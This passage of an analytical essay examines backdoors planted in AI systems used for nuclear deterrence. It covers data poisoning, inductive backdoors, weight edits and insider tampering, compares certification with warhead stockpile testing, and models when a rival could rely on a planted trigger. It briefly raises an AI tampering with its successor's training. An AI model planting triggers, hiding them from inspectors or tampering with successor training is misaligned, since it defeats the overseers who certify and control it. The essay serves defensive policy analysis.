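Verifying a training run shows that the trainer used the registered data, but a few hundred poisoned documents in that data can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a recent attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack works. They also cite inductive backdoors, in which the model arrives at both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the training data. They know of no technique that detects either kind of poisoning.

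Insiders can tamper with the training recipe before anyone registers it. Banerjee and Aarne think an insider attack is moderately likely, and note that the private data used in later training may get less scrutiny than text from the public web. They are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence internal reviews. The usual remedy is to require several people to approve every change. This stops a lone insider from making an unauthorised change, but not from getting a poisoned dataset approved by colleagues who see nothing wrong with it. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono suggests background checks for everyone at AI companies and data centres who handles training data, training algorithms or the model.

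AI systems increasingly write the tools. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. They warn that an AI system with goals of its own might tamper with its successor's training, although they think current models probably lack the ability. An assistant backdoored by a rival would not need such goals to do so. A reviewer could at least find its changes to the training code in the source.

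Training data that an AI system has generated is closer to Thompson's compiler. Alex Cloud and others found in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. A tampered model might pass on its tampering in the same way, and a reviewer would notice nothing in the data. The effect occurs only if both models derive from the same base model, which suggests that the owner could use a remedy like Wheeler's and have a model of unrelated origin generate the data. It is unclear how serious this threat is for planted triggers, because the original experiments passed on general traits, such as a fondness for owls. A missile-warning network has to learn from simulated attacks, so the owner should at least find out which AI tools helped to write the simulator.

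### The IAPS recommendations

Banerjee and Aarne group the available defences under four headings: securing the computers and files used in training, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring and restricting the model in use. They judge all four significantly underdeveloped and recommend that the US government:

- run exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison models on replica equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and participation could become compulsory for large federal contractors by the third year;
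- have its standards agency, NIST, write voluntary security standards with three levels of protection;
- set up a centre through which AI companies and security agencies share information about attacks;
- start research programmes on detecting tampered models, securing training systems and controlling untrusted models.

A deterrent AI would need the highest of the three levels, which should withstand an operation by 1,000 people over several years with a budget approaching $1 billion. Banerjee and Aarne would develop that level last because the technology it needs isn't mature. So by their account, no training process can yet meet the standard needed against a nuclear rival.

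However, these proposals cover only the most advanced general-purpose models. Many of the measures are much easier to apply to a small, specialised network, because its owner can store every snapshot, repeat the whole run and limit the number of people involved.

The proposed exercises resemble Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to attack military networks and exposed serious weaknesses. Miyazono's earlier proposal also used it as a model and put the cost of a pilot at $250 million. Unlike a list of precautions, such exercises would give an owner evidence of how often a determined team gets through. They could still miss attacks that a rival is better at than the team.

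### One certificate for one file

A certificate of the training process applies to one file with one hash. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that small edits to a finished model's weights can plant a trigger, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Banerjee and Aarne had given direct changes to the weights a lower priority because such changes are relatively easy to detect. But their examples were random noise and deleted weights, which damage a model's general performance in a way that a precise edit need not.

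The defence is to compare the model with a trusted copy. If the owner has the hash of the approved file, his computers can recompute it whenever they load the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using a separate hardware channel for this if possible, since an attacker who controls the main computer could make it report the right hash. If someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model, the hashes will differ, and the inspector has to compare the weights themselves. ITPro reports that ordinary fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, whereas the planted edits change a few greatly. An attacker who knows this may be able to make smaller changes to more weights.

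The certificate lapses with every update, because retraining, fine-tuning or compressing the weights to fit a smaller computer produces a new file. Kazuki Egashira and others at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a language model that behaves normally until its user compresses it. If the deterrent AI is a language model, the certificate also has to cover the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, which Banerjee and Aarne note could contain a trigger.

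The owner therefore has a reason to update rarely. But a warning network that is never trained to recognise a rival's new missiles becomes less reliable, even if it contains no planted trigger. If checking a new version takes three months, the owner must either wait that long for the improvement or run an uncertified model in the meantime.

### The Pentagon's doubts about Anthropic

In February and March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government justified the label in a four-page memo, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its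 behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors.

Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has received it. According to evidence that the government didn't rebut, a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before use.

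This is a good answer to the fear that a supplier keeps control after delivery, but it doesn't address what the supplier might have done during training, because a planted trigger needs no later access. The district court remarked that the government's record contained no discussion of why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. Such tests would probably miss a well-chosen trigger, but that is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also found no explanation in the record of how the alleged backdoors would work.

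On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the company didn't fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a separate case under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. By two votes to one, the judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The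 court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Whether or not the court was right on the law, delivering a model as a static file doesn't remove the supplier's influence over updates, because whoever trains the next version decides what goes into it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling still stood then, and the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems.

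## A deterrent that was certified and did not work: the W47 warhead

States have relied for decades on nuclear weapons whose reliability they could not prove. In the 1960s the United States armed missile submarines with the W47, a warhead its designers had judged fit for service. A safety device inside it corroded so badly that perhaps most of the warheads would not have exploded. The United States now certifies its warheads every year without exploding any, and its methods are the closest existing model for certifying a deterrent AI. But they work much better against corrosion than they would against a planted trigger.

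### A safety wire that stuck

The first Polaris submarine went to sea in November 1960 with missiles that each carried one W47. The warhead, designed at the Livermore laboratory in California, had the force of about 600,000 tons of TNT, or 40 Hiroshima bombs. Like other thermonuclear warheads, it worked in two stages. In the first stage, called the primary, ordinary explosive squeezed a hollow ball of plutonium until a chain reaction started. The energy from the primary then set off the larger second stage, called the secondary.

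A warhead is one-point safe if its ordinary explosive can go off at a single point, as in a fire or a crash, without causing a significant nuclear explosion. The W47 was not one-point safe. *NWAS Polaris Part 3*, Naval Gazing's history of the missile, describes a 1958 safety test that produced a 100-ton nuclear explosion. The United States stopped nuclear testing soon afterwards under a moratorium that lasted until 1961, so Livermore could not run the tests it needed for a safer design. Instead, it put a wire containing boron and cadmium inside the plutonium ball to absorb neutrons and prevent a chain reaction. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead armed.

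The wire supported "never" but put "always" at risk, because the warhead could work only if the motor removed the wire. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) write in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that other weapons had used such devices successfully and that the designers had every confidence in the W47. But the mechanism corroded in storage. Naval Gazing reports that the wire reacted with the plutonium and stuck, while other accounts say it became brittle and broke. In either case, some of the wire stayed inside and the warhead was a dud.

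Inspectors found the fault by sampling stored warheads, without a nuclear test. In many of the samples the mechanism didn't finish arming, and the number of duds was growing as the warheads aged. Miller and colleagues say only that "a large fraction" of W47s would have failed. Other published estimates range from 50% to 75%, including a 1966 figure of 75% for the more powerful of the two versions, but their origins are unclear. Engineers found no workable way to repair the mechanism. In the late 1960s Livermore replaced the whole primary with one that was one-point safe without a wire, and confirmed the new design with a nuclear test.

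### What each side knew

Apparently nobody knew about the fault for the first few years. Deterrence depended only on what Soviet leaders believed about Polaris, and they had no reason to think it would fail. In May 1962 the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile across the Pacific, and its W47 warhead exploded at full strength. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* calls this the only complete test of an American strategic nuclear missile.

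The 1962 test was weak evidence about the other warheads. At 95% confidence, one success shows only that at least 5% of them worked. Critics also pointed out that technicians had modified the warhead before the launch. And the test could not have shown how the wires would age. Still, the explosion probably impressed Soviet leaders more than was statistically justified.

Livermore and the Navy must have known about the fault once sampling revealed it, because they had to rebuild the warheads. Published accounts don't record how many others in Washington learned of it, and they contain no sign that the Soviet Union did. The W47 became a public example in the 1980s, during a dispute about nuclear testing. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that many of the facts in their report had never appeared in an unclassified publication.

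Even a well-informed Soviet leader would have had little reason to feel safe. Each Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles. If 75% of the warheads were duds and everything else worked, four warheads per submarine would still have exploded on average. The United States also had bombers and land-based missiles that used other warheads.

### Why more warheads may not help

If each of the 16 warheads had an independent 75% chance of failing, the chance of all 16 failing would have been 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. But warheads of one design share their materials and often their age and storage conditions, so a fault in one makes a fault in the others more likely. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables many or all weapons or systems at once.

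A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the probability of a shared fault that disables every weapon, and *q* the probability that a weapon fails for reasons of its own. The probability that all *N* weapons fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) · *q*ᴺ

With *c* at 1%, *q* at 10% and 16 weapons, the individual failures contribute about one chance in 10 quadrillion and the shared fault contributes 1%. Buying 160 weapons instead of 16 would leave the total at 1% unless some of them didn't share the fault.

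A shared fault can even affect several designs. When the Los Alamos laboratory exploded an aged B43 bomb to see whether it could stay in service longer, radioactive ageing had cut its yield to half of what was expected. Miller and colleagues write that the result was a shock partly because it applied to all similar weapons in the stockpile.

Small differences in manufacture and storage meant that some W47s still worked when others had failed. Every copy of a neural network, however, has exactly the same weights, so a trigger that works on one copy works on all of them if the rival can get the input to each.

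### Certifying a warhead without exploding it

Nuclear tests never proved that American warheads were reliable. According to Miller and colleagues, the laboratories usually exploded a design fewer than ten times in its lifetime. Even if ten out of ten tests succeeded, the true reliability could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. A military planner would want a much higher figure, and the laboratories reached one by relying on the judgement of experienced designers. Miller and colleagues say that assessments of weapon performance depend primarily on this judgement. They add that certification has always been conditional on, for instance, crews replacing short-lived parts on schedule and someone continuing to look for new problems.

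Since the last American test in 1992, the laboratories have relied on four main methods.

**Surveillance.** Each year at least one weapon of every type goes to the Pantex plant in Texas, where specialists examine its components and take material samples, as Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025) explains. Sandia, which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, also has a machine that accelerates, spins, shakes and shocks hardware all at once, because hardware reacts differently to these stresses in combination. Surveillance revealed a serious fault in the W68, the warhead of the Poseidon missile that followed Polaris. Its explosive was decomposing, and the products were damaging the detonators.

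Sampling reliably finds common faults. If half of the warheads were defective, which is the lower estimate for the W47, a sample of five would miss the fault only 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault present in one warhead in a hundred, testers would need a sample of about 300, but such a fault would also weaken the deterrent far less.

Scientists use supercomputers to simulate how the weapon would explode, and they check the simulations against laboratory experiments and the records of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests. Simulations can also reveal mistakes in earlier certificates. Around 1990, new three-dimensional simulations showed that some American warheads, apparently nuclear artillery shells, did not meet the standard for one-point safety.

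A primary has to produce some minimum yield to set off the secondary. The margin *M* is the expected yield minus that minimum. The uncertainty *U* is how far off the expected yield could be because of ageing, manufacturing differences and errors in the models. Scientists want *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1. In an invented example, a primary needs to yield 5 kilotons and scientists expect 8, give or take 1.5. The margin is 3 kilotons and the ratio is 2. If ageing lowers the expected yield to 6.5, the ratio falls to 1 and the warhead needs attention.

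The ratio can mislead if its list of uncertainties is incomplete. The W80, a cruise-missile warhead, had passed extensive non-nuclear tests, even in extreme cold. Just before deployment, Los Alamos exploded one at low temperature, and the primary produced a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the secondary. A redesigned version later passed a test at −65°F (−54°C). Designers who calculated the ratio before the failed test would probably have got a reassuring answer. For a deterrent AI, *U* would have to include the effect of an input chosen by an enemy, and nobody knows how to quantify that effect.

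**The yearly assessment.** The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the responsible officials to assess every weapon type each year. The directors of the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command each write a letter about their own area, and their findings go to the president and Congress. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes nearly 14 months of work by more than 1,000 staff, which ends in a classified assessment of about 100 pages. At Sandia, three independent teams make their own assessments to look for anything the main team missed. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, signed her first assessment letter on 22 September 2025.

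In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands U.S. nuclear forces, endorsed the 2025–26 certification before a Senate committee. Navy Times reported that he saw no need for nuclear tests, although in October 2025 President Trump had ordered the country to resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. Two days before Correll spoke, the State Department's top arms-control official declined to rule out full-scale underground explosions.

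### One in a million

The certificates are most exact about accidents. If the explosive in a warhead goes off at one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The probability that a weapon detonates by mistake must be below one in a million per accident, such as a fire or plane crash, and below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal storage and handling.

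No record of past accidents could establish such numbers. Weaver, in *One in a Million Given the Accident*, notes that nuclear weapons have been in many accidents and that none has caused a nuclear detonation. But by the rule of three, even 100 accidents without a detonation would show only that the probability of one per accident is below about 3%. Weaver lists testing, modelling, analysis and design features as the means of assurance.

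The design features make such small numbers plausible. In 1977 the United States began fitting its weapons with a system that electrically isolates the detonators. It has strong switches that close only in response to particular signals, and weak parts that are meant to fail first in a fire and leave the weapon inert. If two switches each fail independently in one accident in a thousand, both fail in one accident in a million. The calculation would be wrong if a fire damaged both switches in the same way, so engineers have to look for common-mode failures here too.

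Safety tests also depend on choosing the right conditions. During the moratorium, scientists reviewed the data on the B28 bomb and realised that its one-point safety tests had not covered the worst case, even though over a third of all tests of primaries of its type had been for one-point safety. The United States drastically slowed deliveries of the bomb until designers could use data from an earlier test to switch production to a safer version.

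### Whether confidence declines without tests

Two reports from Livermore reached opposite conclusions in October 1987, when Congress was considering tighter limits on testing. Miller and colleagues argued that tests were indispensable. A third of the designs deployed since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of those cases. They expected designers' judgement to deteriorate without new tests, perhaps within three to five years.

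They also doubted that factories could copy old warheads exactly. Suppliers close, materials change, and workers know things that nobody has written down. When Livermore rebuilt the W68 with a more stable explosive, the new version yielded less than expected in its test. The designers couldn't explain why, even though an earlier test had used supposedly the same explosive.

Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, disagreed in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*. He reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited and concluded that the existing stockpile deserved high confidence. He thought it was robust enough for laboratories to trust rebuilt warheads without exploding one. In 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he still recommended that the United States rebuild proven weapons when necessary.

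Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a tested weapon. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, another Livermore paper, argued that the W47 and two other troubled warheads had not been adequately tested before they entered service. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because it is impractical to test one at every temperature and age and in every combat condition.

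The W47 gives each side some support. Livermore added the wire because it could not test a better design, and it later needed a test to confirm the replacement. That is a good argument against putting untested fixes into service. But sampling revealed the corrosion, so the case gives little reason to think that inspectors need nuclear explosions to notice ageing.

A 2002 National Academies review found that the yearly tests of stockpile weapons in the last decade of testing had revealed little about ageing, because nearly all used newly produced weapons. Any surprises came from design or manufacture. In earlier tests, however, both the B43 and a Livermore warhead called the W45 gave only half their expected yield when aged.

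Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported major successes in finding and fixing stockpile problems without nuclear explosions. It judged that the country could keep a safe and reliable stockpile this way, but also reported notable difficulties in maintaining facilities and staff. Scheber (2025) is more pessimistic about the facilities, writing in *Responsive Infrastructure* that the complex that builds and maintains warheads has not been fully operational since 1989, and that the country has extended the lives of ageing warheads instead of replacing them.

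Officials have certified the stockpile for more than three decades since the last test, far beyond the three to five years that Miller and colleagues feared. This is only weak evidence against their forecast, because people whose judgement had deteriorated might still feel confident. The record of faults found and fixed is better evidence, although it can't include faults that everyone has missed.

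The laboratories can also rely less on their own judgement by building in more margin. Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* recounts that in 2007 the government chose a cautious Livermore design for a replacement warhead that was to enter service without a nuclear test. The design was based on an earlier, tested one. With the Cold War over, designers could accept a heavier warhead in return for greater reliability. Congress later stopped funding the project.

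### Corrosion compared with a planted trigger

A deterrent AI would share the W47's basic difficulties. Its owner could not rehearse the event it was built for, one fault could disable every copy, and the final certificate would be an expert judgement. Warhead designers can at least check their judgement against decades of test explosions. AI inspectors can practise on backdoors planted by colleagues, but they have no comparable record of what a hostile state would plant.

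The comparison is much weaker for the fault itself, because corrosion doesn't depend on whether a war has started. A wire that would stick during an attack also sticks on an inspector's bench, so a sample tested in peacetime shows how the weapon would behave in a crisis. A backdoored network fails only when it receives the rival's input, so it would work perfectly in peacetime.

Because of this difference, a clean inspection is stronger evidence for warheads than for a network. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that half his warheads are duds, and that otherwise they all work. If he samples five and they all work, the chance falls to about 0.3%. With a network, he would learn no more from opening five copies than from opening one. If he began with a 10% chance that it contained a well-hidden trigger, he could run a million clean tests and the chance could still be 10%.

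Corrosion also doesn't change to evade inspection, so once inspectors knew about the W47's wires, they could check them in every later sample. But a rival who learns which traces inspectors look for in an AI can design a backdoor that doesn't leave those traces. A saboteur could also damage warheads, but he would need physical access to a great many of them, and an inspector who took one apart would have a good chance of seeing the damage.

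Finally, the United States was the first to learn about the corrosion, so it had time to rebuild the W47 while the Soviet Union still had to treat the warhead as a threat. A rival that plants a trigger in a deterrent AI knows about the weakness from the start, and the owner may find out only when it tries to retaliate and fails.

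## What a rival who planted a trigger can count on

Unlike the Soviet leaders who faced the W47, a rival who planted a trigger knows about the weakness, but he can't be sure the trigger will still work when he attacks. An unprovoked attack makes sense only if the trigger is very reliable, and he has few safe ways to find out whether it is. A less reliable trigger can still make war more likely, because it may encourage him to push harder in a crisis, or to attack first if he thinks the owner is about to attack.

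### How reliable the trigger has to be

Deterrence theory usually starts by comparing expected costs and benefits. The threat of retaliation deters an attack when

*p* · *D* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *D* is the damage it would do and *G* is what the attacker expects to gain. All three are the attacker's own estimates, because he makes the decision. Suppose an attack would gain him 10 and retaliation would cost him 100, in whatever units he uses. These numbers are only illustrative, as are the probabilities that follow. At a 10% chance of retaliation, the expected damage equals the gain, so any higher chance deters him. A deterrent can therefore be quite unreliable and still work.

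Now give him a trigger that prevents retaliation with probability *r*, and assume that retaliation is certain if the trigger fails. The probability of retaliation is then 1 − *r*. Attacking pays only if (1 − *r*) · 100 is less than 10, so *r* has to be above 0.9. For the trigger to prevent retaliation, four conditions have to hold:

1. The backdoor has survived every update since he planted it.
2. The triggering input reaches the model at the right moment.
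3. The model still controls whether the owner retaliates.
4. Nothing else retaliates.

If he gives each condition a probability of 0.9, assuming that the ones before it hold, *r* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That leaves a 34% chance of retaliation and an expected damage of 34, more than three times the gain, so the threat still deters him. To break even, he needs each probability to reach about 0.974, or about one failure in 38 attempts. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that something else will retaliate, *r* can't exceed 0.8, even if he is certain of the other conditions.

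The estimate is higher if his doubts all have the same cause. Suppose an informant in the owner's missile command has told him that all four conditions hold, and his only worry is a 10% chance that the informant is lying. Then *r* is 0.9 instead of 0.66, and he is at the break-even point.

### Getting the input in and keeping everything else quiet

Delivering the input that activates a backdoor may well be harder than planting the backdoor. Lindsay (2019), a political scientist, thinks most nuclear states have some ability to break into a rival's nuclear command systems, but writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". A rival can avoid breaking in if his trigger is something the owner's sensors will detect, such as a certain arrangement of decoys, but he then depends on the weather and the position of the owner's satellites.

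The silenced model may also be only one of several routes to retaliation. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point puts the number of separate systems in American nuclear command at more than 250, on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The owner may have moved the model to a lesser role since the rival last had good information, or kept forces that can retaliate without it.

Even a trigger that silences the deterrent AI completely only delays retaliation, so the rival has to destroy the owner's weapons before the delay ends. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) discusses a similar problem with CANOPY WING, a secret American Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The programme reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send aircraft and submarines false orders in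 computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have used such measures without also striking the Soviet nuclear forces, because an opponent disabled this way would eventually recover its information and its ability to launch, and would then expect an attack.

The simple condition treats retaliation as all or nothing, which overstates the attacker's prospects. Suppose the trigger always works, but 5% of the owner's warheads escape its effects. If those warheads hit the largest cities, they might do 30% of the damage of full retaliation. With full retaliation set at 100, the attacker would then expect to lose 30 and gain 10, so the attack would not be worthwhile even with a perfectly reliable trigger.

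### A rival who fears being attacked first

So far the rival has compared attacking with a peace that costs him nothing. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, allowed for the possibility that waiting is dangerous too. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, wrote a condition for deterrence that amounts to

(1 − *q*) · *P* + *q* · *S* > *A*

where *q* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the owner will strike first, *P* is the value to him of continued peace, *S* is the value of being struck first and *A* is the value of attacking. The two sides are equal when

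*q* = (*P* − *A*)/(*P* − *S*)

Ellsberg called this value the critical risk. If the rival thinks the owner is more likely than this to strike, he prefers to attack.

If peace is worth 0 and being struck first is worth −100, then attacking without a trigger is worth 10 − 100, or −90. The critical risk is therefore 90%, meaning the rival should strike first only if he thinks the chance of being attacked is higher than that. With a trigger that works with probability 0.66, attacking is worth 10 − 34, or −24, and the critical risk falls to 24%. The trigger is still far too unreliable to justify an unprovoked attack, but it makes him much more likely to attack out of fear. Ellsberg warned that a state with a low critical risk might rationally strike on highly ambiguous signs of attack, of the kind warning systems occasionally produce.

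The owner doesn't know that the critical risk has fallen, so he might put bombers on alert to show determination, thinking this is unlikely to provoke a rival who would attack only if 90% sure of being struck. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how small initial probabilities of attack might grow when each side fears what the other fears. A secret trigger makes this worse because the owner misjudges how frightened the rival has to be before he attacks.

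Waiting can also leave a rival worse off even if it doesn't fear a first strike. Ellsberg mentions defeats in a limited war and uprisings at home as events that lower the value of peace. If the rival expects to lose 30 by doing nothing, an attack worth −24 is the better choice, even though the trigger is no more reliable than before. An owner who judges the danger only by the quality of the rival's trigger would miss this reason to attack.

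A trigger that silences a warning network would not stop an attack that the owner starts, so the rival can benefit from it only by striking first. A trigger that blocks launch orders might stop the owner's attack without the rival firing anything. That would give the rival a less destructive option than striking first, but it would probably still be reluctant to rely on an untested trigger for its survival.

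### Attitudes to risk, and smaller prizes

A risk-averse rival gives a catastrophic loss extra weight. If he counts the damage from retaliation as 300 instead of 100, *r* has to exceed about 0.967, and each of the four conditions needs a probability of about 0.992. Risk aversion therefore strengthens deterrence in peacetime, but it helps much less once he fears an attack, because he faces the same kind of loss whether he strikes or waits. If he also counts being struck first as −300, his critical risk rises only from 24% to 31%.

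Most disputes between nuclear states are about something smaller than the other side's destruction. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains how such states can still put pressure on each other when neither can credibly threaten a suicidal attack. In a crisis, each takes steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control, until one side finds the risk too high and backs down. Thomas Schelling called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance", which is also the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail.

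A trigger lets the rival push further without changing his resolve in this sense. Suppose he wants territory worth 5 to him, and a nuclear strike on him would be a loss of 100. He will then accept a roughly 5% risk of being struck. Without a trigger, he has to back down once the chance of nuclear war reaches that level. If he expects the trigger to prevent retaliation 66% of the time, only about a third of wars would bring a strike on him, so he can keep going until the chance of war is about 15%. This assumes he could use the trigger before the owner's missiles were on their way, which he can't count on in a war that starts by accident. Even a modest improvement in his odds could tempt him to take a little more risk over a border or an island.

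Powell's analysis of missile defence describes a similar effect. He concludes that a defence would make the United States only modestly freer to act unless it were very good. It would probably also raise the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States unless it were extremely effective. This result doesn't depend on American leaders overrating their defence, because having it would lead them to press harder in a crisis.

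An imperfect trigger is probably more dangerous than an imperfect missile defence, because the other side can see a missile defence. Powell expects a weaker opponent to become more likely to back down when it faces such a defence. A state that doesn't know its AI contains a trigger has no reason to become more cautious. In the resulting crisis, as Gartzke and Lindsay describe it, the attacker knows it need not yield, while the target stands firm because it overestimates its own position.

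The trigger may also affect how much force the rival uses. In another model of brinkmanship, Powell finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. By the same logic, a rival who thinks his trigger has shifted the balance of resolve in his favour might send a larger army to seize the same territory.

### Why he can't simply test it

Testing the trigger would reduce the rival's doubt about whether it works, but the result would be hard to learn and the test could expose the trigger. A silenced warning network looks normal in peacetime, so the rival would need a real missile for it to miss. He could send the trigger during one of his own routine missile tests, but he would then have to find out what the network reported, which the owner keeps secret. The owner's other sensors would probably record the launch, and engineers would want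 to know why the network had missed it.

If the engineers find the triggering input, the rival may lose the trigger, especially if the engineers can work out the key from that input, as with the random-feature backdoor. Gartzke and Lindsay cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the vulnerabilities it exploited within weeks of its discovery. An intelligence service that values its secret access will therefore be reluctant to use it just to check that it works.

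A safer test is to steal a copy of the current weights and run it on his own computers. This could settle whether the backdoor survived in that version, so the owner has reason to keep the weights secret even after delivery. The rival still wouldn't know whether he could get the input to the working model or what else might retaliate. The stolen file might also be bait. Gartzke and Lindsay note that defenders set up decoy systems to trap intruders, and an owner who had found the trigger could leave the old model where a spy would find it.

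Any test result also goes out of date. Further training often leaves a backdoor in place, but an owner who retrains from scratch on clean data can remove one without knowing it was there, and the rival may not hear about the retraining. If each update has a 2% chance of removing the backdoor, the probability that it survives is 0.98 after one update and 0.96 after two, which is below the 0.974 the rival needs. If the chance is 10% per update, the backdoor is more likely than not to be gone after seven.

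This decay deters a cautious rival, but it could hurry one who already intends to attack, because his trigger will probably never be more reliable than it is now. Gartzke and Lindsay see the same pressure in CANOPY WING. Using it would have shown the Soviet Union what to fix, so CANOPY WING's planners could expect to use it only once.

### Crypto AG, a planted weakness that its owners could check

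Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is the best-documented case of a government hiding weaknesses in equipment that other governments trusted. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, draws on internal CIA and West German histories. The CIA and West German intelligence agreed in June 1970 to buy the company secretly for about $5.75 million. It sold machines to more than 120 countries.

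The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the inner workings of a 1967 cipher machine. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could seem to produce an endless stream of random characters but repeat itself soon enough for the agency's computers to break the code. The manufacturer's secret owners later required every such weakness to escape the usual statistical tests and to look like a human mistake if anyone found it. A rival would want much the same from a backdoor in a neural network.

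But the spies could check their work in a way that the planter of a trigger cannot. Each intercepted message they could read showed that the weakness was still there, and reading it left no trace in the customer's machine. In 1977, the NSA complained that Syria's diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable. A Crypto engineer had apparently fixed the machines during visits to Damascus, without permission from headquarters. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, but two years passed without any useful intelligence. The company sent someone to investigate, and he found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

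A rival who planted a trigger could suffer either setback without noticing. An engineer might unknowingly remove the backdoor, with the same effect as the Crypto engineer's work in Syria. The owner might also stop using the model, leaving the backdoor about as useless to the rival as the machines in the Nigerian warehouse. In either case, the rival might find out only when he attacked and the trigger failed to prevent retaliation.

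Espionage also tolerates failure much better than a first strike does, because a spy who can't read one message can try the next, while an attacker has to succeed the first time. According to the CIA's history, American spies could read 80% to 90% of Iran's messages, which was an extraordinary success. With the numbers above, a trigger that worked 80% to 90% of the time would still not justify an unprovoked attack.

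Crypto's history suggests that a planted weakness can survive even after buyers become suspicious. Argentina suspected its machines during the 1982 Falklands War but accepted a false explanation from a Crypto adviser who worked with the NSA. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 but later went on buying the company's equipment. The CIA didn't sell off the company's assets until 2018. Because the spies controlled the manufacturer, they could put a weakness in each new model. A rival who secretly controls the company that trains a deterrent AI could likewise plant the trigger again with every update, and would then have little doubt that it had survived. The Soviet Union and China avoided this problem by never buying from Crypto, because they suspected it had ties to the West.

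### When the rival's confidence is wrong

Deterrence works only if the rival knows, or at least suspects, that his trigger may be gone. Suppose the owner removes it during routine retraining and tells nobody. The true value of *r* is now zero, but a rival who still puts it at 0.95 expects to gain from attacking, so he attacks and the owner retaliates. Gartzke and Lindsay illustrate the general point with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but keeps it secret, so it deters nobody.

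Better intelligence may not correct such mistakes. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), one of the main arguments of Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) is that better sensors and automated tracking won't bring total awareness, because reasoning under uncertainty has limits. Opponents can still hide and mislead. Geist was writing about the search for weapons, but a rival trying to learn which model the owner uses and what it still controls has a similar problem, because the owner can change the model, lie about it or leak false documents.

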